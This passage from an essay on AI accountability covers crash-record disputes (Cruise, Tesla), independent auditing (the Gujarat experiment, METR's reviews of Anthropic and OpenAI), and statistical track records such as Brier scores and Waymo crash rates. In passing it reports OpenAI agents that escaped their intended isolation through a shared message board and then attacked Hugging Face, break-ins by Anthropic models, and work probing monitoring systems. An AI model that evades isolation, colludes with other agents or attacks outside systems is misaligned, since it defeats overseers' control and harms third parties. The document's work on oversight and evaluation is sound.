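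Audita finds an agent culpable only if the agent caused harm and breached a duty that someone registered in advance. This seems fair, but it gives a lot of power to whoever writes the duties. When Du and Chen changed only the duties and kept the facts of their incidents the same, the finding of culpability flipped in 69.8% of cases. If the airline's rules allow its agent to search by surname and take the first result, Audita will report that the agent caused the loss but breached no duty.

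Du and Chen tested Audita on their own benchmark of simulated accidents, based on 42 public records of accidents with robots, and Audita recovered the correct grades in every type of accident. They also gave it 300 accidents that were nobody's fault. Audita blamed no one, while language models acting as judges named a culprit every time, even when "NONE" was one of the options. Forged entries in an unsigned copy of the record shifted blame to an innocent party in all 450 trials, but the signed version rejected every forgery.

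These results depend on conditions that few deployments meet. All influence between agents has to pass through the recorded channel, nobody can have stolen a signing key, and the system must be able to rerun events exactly. An airline that rents a model running on someone else's servers usually can't rerun events exactly, so it would get only a statistical estimate. On 184 logs that nobody could replay, the kind most organisations keep today, a reduced version of Audita picked the right agent 41% of the time, compared with 41% to 51% for the language-model judges. Du and Chen have not yet tested Audita on physical robots or commercial systems. They intend its findings as evidence for insurers, regulators and courts, which would still have to decide who is liable.

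### Who holds the record

A log can meet every standard so far and still be stored on the servers of the company under investigation. The forum may then depend on that company to find the log, hand it over and describe it honestly. Two crashes show how this can go wrong.

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its sensors did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

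Cruise had video of all this. The next morning, its employees described the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show the video, but technical problems kept the part with the dragging from playing. Cruise's written report that afternoon also left out the dragging, although the form asked for details of what happened after the crash. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day but never corrected the report, even when it filed a further one ten days after the crash.

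NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024). That November, Cruise admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. The company agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine, a safety compliance programme and annual reports to prosecutors (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Prosecutors could still prosecute the original charge if Cruise broke the terms of the three-year agreement.

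NHTSA had the video within a day and could check Cruise's account against it, which it could not have done if Cruise had kept the only copy. But a regulator with many crashes to review relies on written reports to decide which videos to watch closely.

In the other case, the people seeking the data waited for years. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He bent down to look for his phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

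The car recorded what its cameras detected. Electrek (2025) reports from the trial transcript that, within about three minutes of the crash, the car packed the data into a "collision snapshot", uploaded it to Tesla and deleted its own copy. The deletion was routine, and a deleted file can stay on a chip until something overwrites it. About two months later, a police investigator took the car's control units to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data was corrupted.

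From May 2023 onwards, the plaintiffs asked for the data. Tesla replied that it had searched its indexes, had not found the snapshot and had concluded that the car never sent it. In August 2024 the plaintiffs got the control units from the Florida Highway Patrol. Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* describes how a hacker working for the plaintiffs opened a copy of the contents and found the snapshot within minutes. He also found Tesla's confirmation that it had received the upload. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) states that Tesla had the snapshot "on its servers all along".

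Tesla and the plaintiffs disagree about why Tesla failed to produce the data. A Tesla engineer testified that someone at the company had probably acted to delete the copy from its central database. The plaintiffs alleged deliberate concealment and asked the court to rule against Tesla without a trial, or at least to treat Autopilot as defective. Tesla called the failure a reasonable mistake or, at worst, negligence. Judge Beth Bloom found insufficient evidence that the failure was intentional, but she ordered Tesla to repay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering the data.

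At trial, both sides said the snapshot supported their case. A video made from it shows the car detecting a vehicle from about 170 feet away and a pedestrian from about 116 feet. At 62 mph, the car would cover those distances in roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. Tesla argued that an attentive driver had time to react, and the plaintiffs argued that the car should have warned him. The record established what the car detected, but the jury still had to decide what the car and its driver should have done.

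In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, about $243 million in total. Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026). *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), a case page from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group that supports Tesla, lists the company's appeal as pending. Florida, Alabama and Georgia also support Tesla and want the court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

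The plaintiffs got the data because a second copy had survived outside Tesla's control. Signing the snapshot would not have helped them while the only accessible copy was on a server where Tesla said it could not find it, but a receipt would have proved years earlier that the snapshot existed. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the autonomous-vehicle safety expert Philip Koopman advises people involved in serious Tesla crashes to make sure that nobody touches the car's computer, which is roughly how investigators treat an aircraft's flight recorders. This precaution may not work for much longer, since the hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has tightened its controls and that he could not extract the data from such a crash today.

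### Privacy, surveillance and cost

People in the records would have good reason to object to recording everything and giving copies to outsiders, even though the points above could be taken as an argument for it. Koopman says the memory card inside a Tesla can hold data going back to the day of purchase. That data is valuable evidence after a crash, but nearly all of it concerns trips on which nothing went wrong.

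The airline has the same problem on a smaller scale. Deciding rule 2 required a customer's name, which is personal data. The airline could record only whether the name matched the ticket, which would be enough to decide the rule. But an auditor investigating a mistake by the airline's software would then have to trust the software that compared the names. Nian and colleagues suggest redaction, encryption and selective recording, but acknowledge that they have not shown which of these would leave a record good enough for an audit. They also note that full records can conflict with data minimisation, the principle in European privacy law that organisations should collect no more personal data than they need.

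Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving each audience its own view of the same record, so Marta could look up the cancellation without reading Daniel's chat. This limits who sees the data, but the airline still has to collect and protect all of it.

Staff have more to lose than customers, because the system records them all day. Audita treats human supervisors as participants whose messages are signed and whose failures to intervene are graded. If an airline employee approved 200 cancellations in a shift, the record would show how long she spent on each one and every mistake she let through, but it might not show that her manager had set the target of 200. A detailed record of the people closest to an action can shift blame to them from those who designed their work.

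Detailed records also take computing time and money. Audita's running time doubles with each extra command it has to consider, and it can handle only about eight within a second. Storage and review add to the cost, and a large archive of customers' chats is an attractive target for thieves.

I think the right default is to keep full records of actions that are hard to undo, such as cancellations and payments, and to keep less about everything else. But this compromise requires somebody to guess in advance which steps will matter. In Marta's case, the agent went wrong between a search and the cancellation. Many organisations would log the search, which changes nothing, only briefly. A full record of the cancellation alone would show whose ticket the agent cancelled, but not that it had two to choose from.

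## Independent measurement

Suppose the airline now keeps the right records and announces that its agent cancels the wrong passenger's ticket only once in every 50,000 cancellations. Marta can't tell whether that is true. The airline chose which chats to examine and what to count as a mistake, its own employees did the counting, and it could have withheld the figure if it had been worse.

Independent measurement means measurement by someone whose selection, pay, access and freedom to publish the measured party does not control. Few arrangements manage this completely, and five questions help to judge how close one comes:

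1. Who chooses the measurer? If the airline does, it can hire an auditor known for going easy on clients and drop one who isn't.
2. Who pays? An auditor who lives on the airline's fees has a reason to keep the airline happy, even if a regulator picked her.
3. Who sets the scope? The airline might ask her to check how quickly the agent answers and leave out whose tickets it cancels.
4. Who controls access to the evidence? She will find few mistakes if the airline picks the chats she reads.
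5. Who can stop publication? A damning report does nothing for Marta if the airline can bury it.

A good answer to one question doesn't make up for a bad answer to another. If a regulator chose and paid the auditor but the airline decided which logs she saw, she could be honest and still learn very little.

### Internal reviewers and AI reviewers

A company's internal review team isn't independent, because the company appoints it, pays it, directs it and owns its findings. It may still be good at its job, and Anthropic's own staff did find the break-ins by its models. But insiders also miss things. In March 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities.

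A second AI model that checks the first is no more independent than the team that runs it. The airline could have another model read every chat and flag any cancellation where the names don't match, which would probably have caught Marta's case. But the airline would choose that model, write its instructions and decide who saw the flags. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the danger from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend, and includes Claude's review of that assessment. Claude may have made good points, but Anthropic trained it. Using a rival company's model would avoid that problem, but Anthropic would still control what the reviewer read and what happened to its review.

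### The audit experiment in Gujarat

The clearest evidence that independence changes results comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid an audit firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year to measure air and water pollution. The system was strict on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. The rules also fixed the format of the report, which went to the regulator as well as the plant. The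 plants therefore had little formal control beyond choosing and paying the auditor.

That was enough to make the audits unreliable. Plants under the old system paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Many auditors evidently skipped at least some of the measurements.

To check the reports, the researchers sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat the readings at the same spots without warning. These back-checks gave very different results. For dust from boiler chimneys, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, while the back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors had reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit. A reading just under the limit is easy to invent and presumably attracts less attention than a spotless one.

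The researchers randomly assigned about half of the 473 plants in the study to a reformed system with four parts:

- **Random assignment:** each plant had to use the auditor it was given.
- **Central payment:** auditors got a flat fee from a common pool, set at 45,000 rupees so that it covered the cost of real measurements and a small profit.
- **Back-checks:** engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings.
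- **Pay for accuracy:** in the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the researchers back-checked both groups:

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
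| Dust readings just under the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems in the same year, and these firms each reported higher pollution at plants that had neither chosen nor paid them, so a move of better auditors to the reformed plants doesn't fully explain the change.

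The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants, about a fifth of the usual spread in readings. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator reserving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten. Honest readings would presumably have reduced pollution less if nobody had been able to act on them.

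The plants got every part of the reform at once, so the experiment can't show which part caused the results. The researchers have some non-experimental evidence that pay for accuracy helped in the second year, but they can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and back-checks. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. Without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still win an auditor business, and back-checks alone would be a weak deterrent. Without back-checks, a plant could top up the flat fee with a bribe. Random assignment also achieves little if the fee is too low to pay for measurements.

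Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to other industries, and there is a particular reason to doubt that they carry over to AI. Back-checks work because two competent teams that sample the same chimney a few days apart should get similar numbers. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control (Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). An auditor who depends on her client has much the same incentives in both cases, but bias is harder to prove without an agreed way to measure.

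### Six days at OpenAI

For a long time, outside evaluators usually tested an AI model only when it was finished, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is too late. A company may use a dangerous model internally long before anyone outside sees it. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures and monitoring, which a test of the model doesn't assess. And a model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion because it evaluates AI models and hopes to do more of this work, but the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face supports it. OpenAI's agents broke into that company during an internal test, so no check of a finished product would have caught them.

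After the attack, OpenAI let three outsiders investigate. Two were from METR, and the third, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, worked under contract to METR. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had set up a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents later took part in the attack. The investigators also found that some records of the agents' actions were unreliable.

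OpenAI chose to bring in METR. METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. This seems a fairly minor problem, since METR used the credits for the investigation itself.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and the team had seven questions to answer about what the agents did and why. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, OpenAI's own investigation, and its plans to fix the problem. Readers can therefore learn a lot about the agents from the report, but almost nothing about whether OpenAI behaved responsibly, which is what a forum would most want to judge.

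Access improved as the work went on. The original plan was for two days on OpenAI's premises at the end of July. OpenAI invited the team back for two days in early August, after the team asked how the data had been put together, and for two more in mid-August, after the team complained that the data was incomplete. The investigators ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, which still left out a small fraction of the relevant activity. Because there was so much text, they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, so their findings could contain mistakes even though the investigators were independent.

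The two sides agreed at the outset that the investigators could publish a general description of the scope and terms of their work, and that OpenAI could redact any other nonpublic information. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. According to the investigators, OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions, except where the report says so.

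Some of the best criticism of these terms comes from the investigators. Wijk and colleagues write that METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in. These concerns "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redacting the report. OpenAI also commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone, and the team made changes in response. The investigators stand by their substantive claims, but readers can't tell which sentences would have been harsher if METR had not needed to be invited back.

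OpenAI let outside investigators in while its own investigation was still under way and gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. It also extended their access twice when they asked for more, though it could have stopped after the first two days if it had only wanted a favourable report. The investigators call OpenAI very forthcoming.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has also reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. On 20 October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which covers the same part of the August report that Claude had reviewed. They describe their work as relatively lightweight because they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

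Anthropic had the right to redact any part of this review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers made minor changes after its feedback but did not change their conclusions. This is reassuring about that one review but less so about the arrangement, because if Anthropic had vetoed a review, the public might never have known it existed. An unused veto can also affect what people write, though there is no sign that this one did.

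The reviewers had started work before Anthropic offered wider access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. The new terms appear to drop the veto, according to the headline of a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic can still require some redactions. Under the announcement's standard for independence, evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. This standard covers pay well, but it leaves Anthropic free to choose its evaluators and to stop inviting them.

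On 5 November, METR published a much deeper study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. If each model helps to build the next one, outsiders may have less and less time to check any of them. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, and they conducted about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. As at OpenAI, METR accepted free model use but no payment.

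Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times the old rate. Its main calculation from test scores gave 1.9, and other reasonable analytic choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

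The study also let an outsider compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) presents that comparison. In its public report in August, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below 2 and said a higher factor seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public statement wasn't false, but nobody outside the company could have known how close the estimate was to 2.

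METR also disagreed with Anthropic on a more important matter. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. METR had reviewed the same section of Anthropic's February report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), published in May, where it wrote that it expected Anthropic to update the report's public version.

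However, readers can't check most of the reasoning behind the November assessment. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Brinsa adds that Anthropic could refuse individual requests for evidence, and that METR neither requested nor was given the chance to try the unreleased models itself.

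METR seems not to have published the findings of its separate investigation into the Claude break-ins yet. On 5 December 2026, its home page featured the OpenAI investigation and the November assessment but no report on the Claude incidents, though the page isn't a full list of publications. The public account of those incidents still comes from Anthropic itself.

### OpenAI's pilot programme

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside researchers "employee level" access. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The agreed access is more limited than Altman promised. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months inside the company with "scoped rules of access", looking for signs that models try to subvert their own training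 or oversight (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees, but welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors, since nobody was forcing OpenAI to do it. OpenAI says the pilot fulfils its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz finds that plausible. The pilot could fulfil the accord and still be more restrictive than Altman promised, because the accord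 may ask for less than he offered.

OpenAI has agreed that its assessors from Apollo Research may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. This term is worth copying in other agreements because it at least lets evaluators tell the public what they could not access.

### Objections to letting outsiders in

Companies have real secrets, and some would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the November redactions by arguing that the missing details had commercial value and might help rival labs speed up. He also conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. For anyone worried about a race between AI companies, the point about rival labs is a better argument than most appeals to trade secrets, because publishing methods for faster research could make the race worse.

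The need for secrecy is more an argument against publication than against access, because evaluators can see secrets without passing them on. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

Cotra would still object that private access isn't enough. An ordinary auditor can give just a verdict because everyone knows the standard she applied, but an evaluator of AI risk has to make up much of the standard as she goes. Other researchers can't challenge or improve that standard without seeing the evidence. This seems right, and it means that each redaction does some harm even when the evaluator is completely trustworthy. A reasonable compromise would be to show the withheld evidence to a second outside team, which could say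 publicly whether it reached the same conclusion.

Giving outsiders access also creates a security risk, because each one is another target for thieves. In March 2026 attackers stole a METR key that let them run up charges on publicly available models, and in May others probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by accident. METR (2026) believes that nobody obtained sensitive information, but it considers both incidents near-misses and has increased its spending on security. Evaluators who work at the company on its own machines take less data away with them, but they depend on the company for workspace and equipment.

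Secrecy can also protect the evaluator. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts. Hiding the prompts would make it hard for a developer to prepare its model for the test.

The shortage of qualified people is harder to get around. METR appears in nearly every case above, and earlier in 2026 it assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise (METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026)). The field is also small enough for evaluators and developers to know one another. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes flatly that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that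 an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

None of the five questions would reveal a friendship, so this is a fair addition. METR's public disagreements with Anthropic are evidence that it isn't a compliant reviewer, but they don't show what it would do in a case that threatened the company's business. More evaluators would help. Anthropic says it is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and talking to others, including Hugging Face. OpenAI's protocols cover disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. According to EconoTimes, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, says that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Tests that someone else can repeat would make friendships between evaluators and companies less important.

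The last and most serious objection is that the evaluators' access depends on the companies' goodwill. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators in September, he compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges replies that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, whereas a bank can't remove its supervisor. METR itself has said, in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it never meant to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight or accountability. Voluntary access is still worth having, since without it the public would know much less about both companies, but it is most likely to disappear when the findings are bad and outsiders need it most.

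A legal duty would remove some of this dependence. MINT Research reports that from 2028 Illinois will require independent audits of AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But the developers will commission these audits themselves, as Gujarat's plants did before the reform. A public body could instead assign auditors at random, pay them from a pool that all developers contribute to, and have a second team repeat a random fifth of the tests. Because so few organisations are qualified, random assignment would have few auditors to choose from, and the second team might well come from the same organisation as the first.

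## Scored track records

If an independent auditor confirms the airline's figure of one wrong cancellation in 50,000 for the month she examined, she still can't say whether the airline's own staff do better or whether the rate will stay the same after the next software update. To answer those questions, she needs a scored track record, which is a full series of results from one identifiable system, graded by a rule fixed in advance. Banks keep such records for their risk models, and airlines have long had published accident rates, but few AI agents have anything comparable.

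A scored track record has six parts:

1. **A stable identity.** All the results come from one agent with a known model, instructions and permissions.
2. **A complete denominator.** The airline counts every cancellation the agent attempted, including the ones nobody complained about.
3. **An outcome checked against the world.** The tool's "success" message doesn't count. Someone has to establish whether the passenger who lost the ticket had wanted to cancel it.
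4. **A scoring rule fixed in advance.** The airline decides before it looks whether a wrong cancellation that staff reverse within the hour is still an error.
5. **A comparison.** This could be the airline's staff, or another agent doing the same work.
6. **Open publication.** Outsiders can see the results, bad months included.

The third part usually takes the most work, partly because mistakes surface late. If the agent wrongly cancels a ticket in March for a flight in May, the passenger may not notice until May. An airline that scored March's cancellations on 1 April would count many of the agent's mistakes as successes.

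### Records that lack some of the parts

The log of an airline's AI agent may record every cancellation and which version of the agent made it. But the log usually doesn't include checked outcomes, grades or comparisons, and the airline rarely publishes it.

A benchmark score has a scoring rule and allows comparison, since every model attempts the same tasks. But its denominator counts test tasks rather than real ones, and the test's designers define the outcome. An agent that gets 99% of invented bookings right may do much worse with real customers, who misspell their names and change their minds.

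Incident databases collect reports from real use but don't record how much use produced them. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 reports of AI agents misbehaving, collected from public posts by users. A language model sorted the reports and rated 121 of them severe. The project describes them as reports, not verified events. If the number of reports doubled next year, it could mean that agents had become worse or that twice as many people were using them.

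Customer ratings are even weaker evidence about harm to others. Not everyone affected responds, and those who do each apply their own standard. Daniel would probably have given the airline's agent five stars, because it was quick and told him everything was fine. Marta never used the chat, so she would not have received the survey.

### Scoring an agent that states its confidence

Some agents can attach a probability to what they do, such as a 99% chance that they have found the right booking. The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, grades these statements. For each case, subtract the outcome (1 if the agent was right, 0 if it was wrong) from the stated probability and square the result. The score is the average over all N cases:

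Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Zero is perfect, and an agent that always said 50% would get 0.25. Here are three imaginary agents that each choose the right booking in 90 cases out of 100, a far worse error rate than any airline would accept but one that keeps the arithmetic simple:

| Agent | Stated confidence | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% every time | (90 × 0.01² + 10 × 0.99²) / 100 | 0.098 |
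| B | 90% every time | (90 × 0.1² + 10 × 0.9²) / 100 | 0.090 |
| C | 99% on 80 clear cases, all right; 50% on 20 doubtful ones, half right | (80 × 0.01² + 20 × 0.5²) / 100 | 0.050 |

Agent A scores worst because it is overconfident. B's confidence matches its average accuracy but doesn't distinguish easy cases from hard ones. C's does, so the airline could let C handle the 80 clear cases and require it to ask the customer for a booking reference in the other 20. With two bookings under "Reyes" and no other information, C would have reported 50% confidence, and Marta would probably still have her seat.

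An agent can't improve its expected score by misstating its confidence. If the true chance of being right is q and the agent states p, its expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term doesn't depend on what the agent states, and the first is smallest when p equals q.

The Brier score is much less useful for rare errors, which are better counted directly. An agent that always claimed certainty would score 0.001 if it was wrong once in 1,000 cancellations and 0.0001 if it was wrong once in 10,000. Both scores look nearly perfect, but at the higher error rate the agent would strand ten times as many passengers. The score also doesn't reflect how serious a mistake is, so a passenger losing a cheap ticket counts the same as one missing a funeral.

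### What a clean run proves

Counting has a difficulty of its own, because a short run without errors proves very little. If an agent fails with probability p on each task and the tasks are independent, the chance of n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run is the one that would produce such a run only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

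By the statistical rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the airline agent's error rate is about 1 in 1,000 after 3,000 cancellations without a mistake. At 212 cancellations an hour, the agent would complete that many in about 14 hours. To support the claimed rate of 1 in 50,000, it would need 150,000 cancellations without a mistake, which would take about a month.

If the airline's staff cancel the wrong ticket once in every 5,000 cancellations, then 3,000 cancellations without a mistake would not show that the agent is better than they are. The staff would average 0.6 mistakes over that many cancellations, and more than half the time they would make none.

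Suppose that after 100,000 cancellations, the agent has made 8 mistakes and the staff have made 20. If the two were equally error-prone, a gap at least that wide would appear by chance only about 4% of the time. This looks like good evidence that the agent is less error-prone, provided that it and the staff had equally difficult cases.

Most surname searches return a single booking, so they don't test what the agent does when it finds several. If only 1 search in 100 returns several bookings, 3,000 cancellations without an error include about 30 like Marta's. The upper bound on the error rate for cases like hers is therefore about 1 in 10.

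### Robotaxi crash records

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, probably has the best public track record of any AI system in use. Its latest results cover over 270 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in five US metropolitan areas. Its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. Both figures include crashes that were the other driver's fault.

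Waymo's results up to March, which cover 220.6 million miles, break down the injury crashes by area:

| Area | Miles (millions) | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 80.6 | 0.57 | 2.03 | −72% |
| San Francisco | 67.1 | 0.70 | 7.25 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 51.8 | 0.91 | 2.42 | −62% |
| Austin | 15.8 | 0.70 | 3.35 | −79% |
| Atlanta | 5.4 | 0.93 | 6.60 | −86% |
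| All | 220.6 | 0.71 | 3.91 | −82% |

Waymo's rate varies fairly little between cities, but the human benchmark in San Francisco is more than three times the one in Phoenix. Much of the difference between a 62% and a 90% reduction therefore comes from the benchmark.

Waymo builds the benchmark from police crash reports and state mileage data for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of a city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate, because the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this correction, Waymo's 82% reduction would be about 73%. Waymo doesn't make this correction for crashes in which an airbag deployed, and the reduction for those is also 82%.

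Even the choice of unit can reverse a comparison like this. In 2022 the United States had about 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so comparing its rate with 1.9 instead of 3.3 would make its cars look much more dangerous than they are.

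The benchmark still doesn't adjust for time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night, and it includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo says that nobody publishes the data needed for a comparison with taxi drivers. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half the miles Waymo drives in California carry no passenger. An empty car has nobody inside to injure, which lowers the injury rate. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes have fallen by a similar amount. Empty miles also raise the question of whether to count miles or journeys. If half of all Waymo's miles were empty, it would have 1.42 injury crashes for every million miles it drove with a passenger, still 64% below the human rate per mile.

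The zero crash counts in the record need the most caution. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta because its cars had none there. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.56 crashes per million miles for the 5.4 million miles driven, more than twice the human benchmark of 0.23. Austin's zero is also inconclusive, with a bound of 0.19 against a benchmark of 0.17. Los Angeles has enough miles for its zero to indicate a rate below the human benchmark, since the bound there is 0.06 and the benchmark is 0.15.

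#### Who produces the figures

Waymo chose the method, did the calculations and published the results, so the record is not an independent measurement. But the company has published its methods in peer-reviewed papers and offers its data for download so that others can repeat the calculations. Waymo (2025) also keeps release notes that explain changes to the data and methods and link to earlier versions. Readers can use these notes to check whether a change in method improved the result.

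Waymo doesn't fully control the crash data. Under NHTSA's Standing General Order, companies that operate automated vehicles must report every crash involving an alleged injury or an airbag deployment, along with many minor ones. NHTSA can investigate reports that seem inconsistent. Reporting still depends on the company's honesty, as Cruise's false report showed, but concealment can lead to prosecution.

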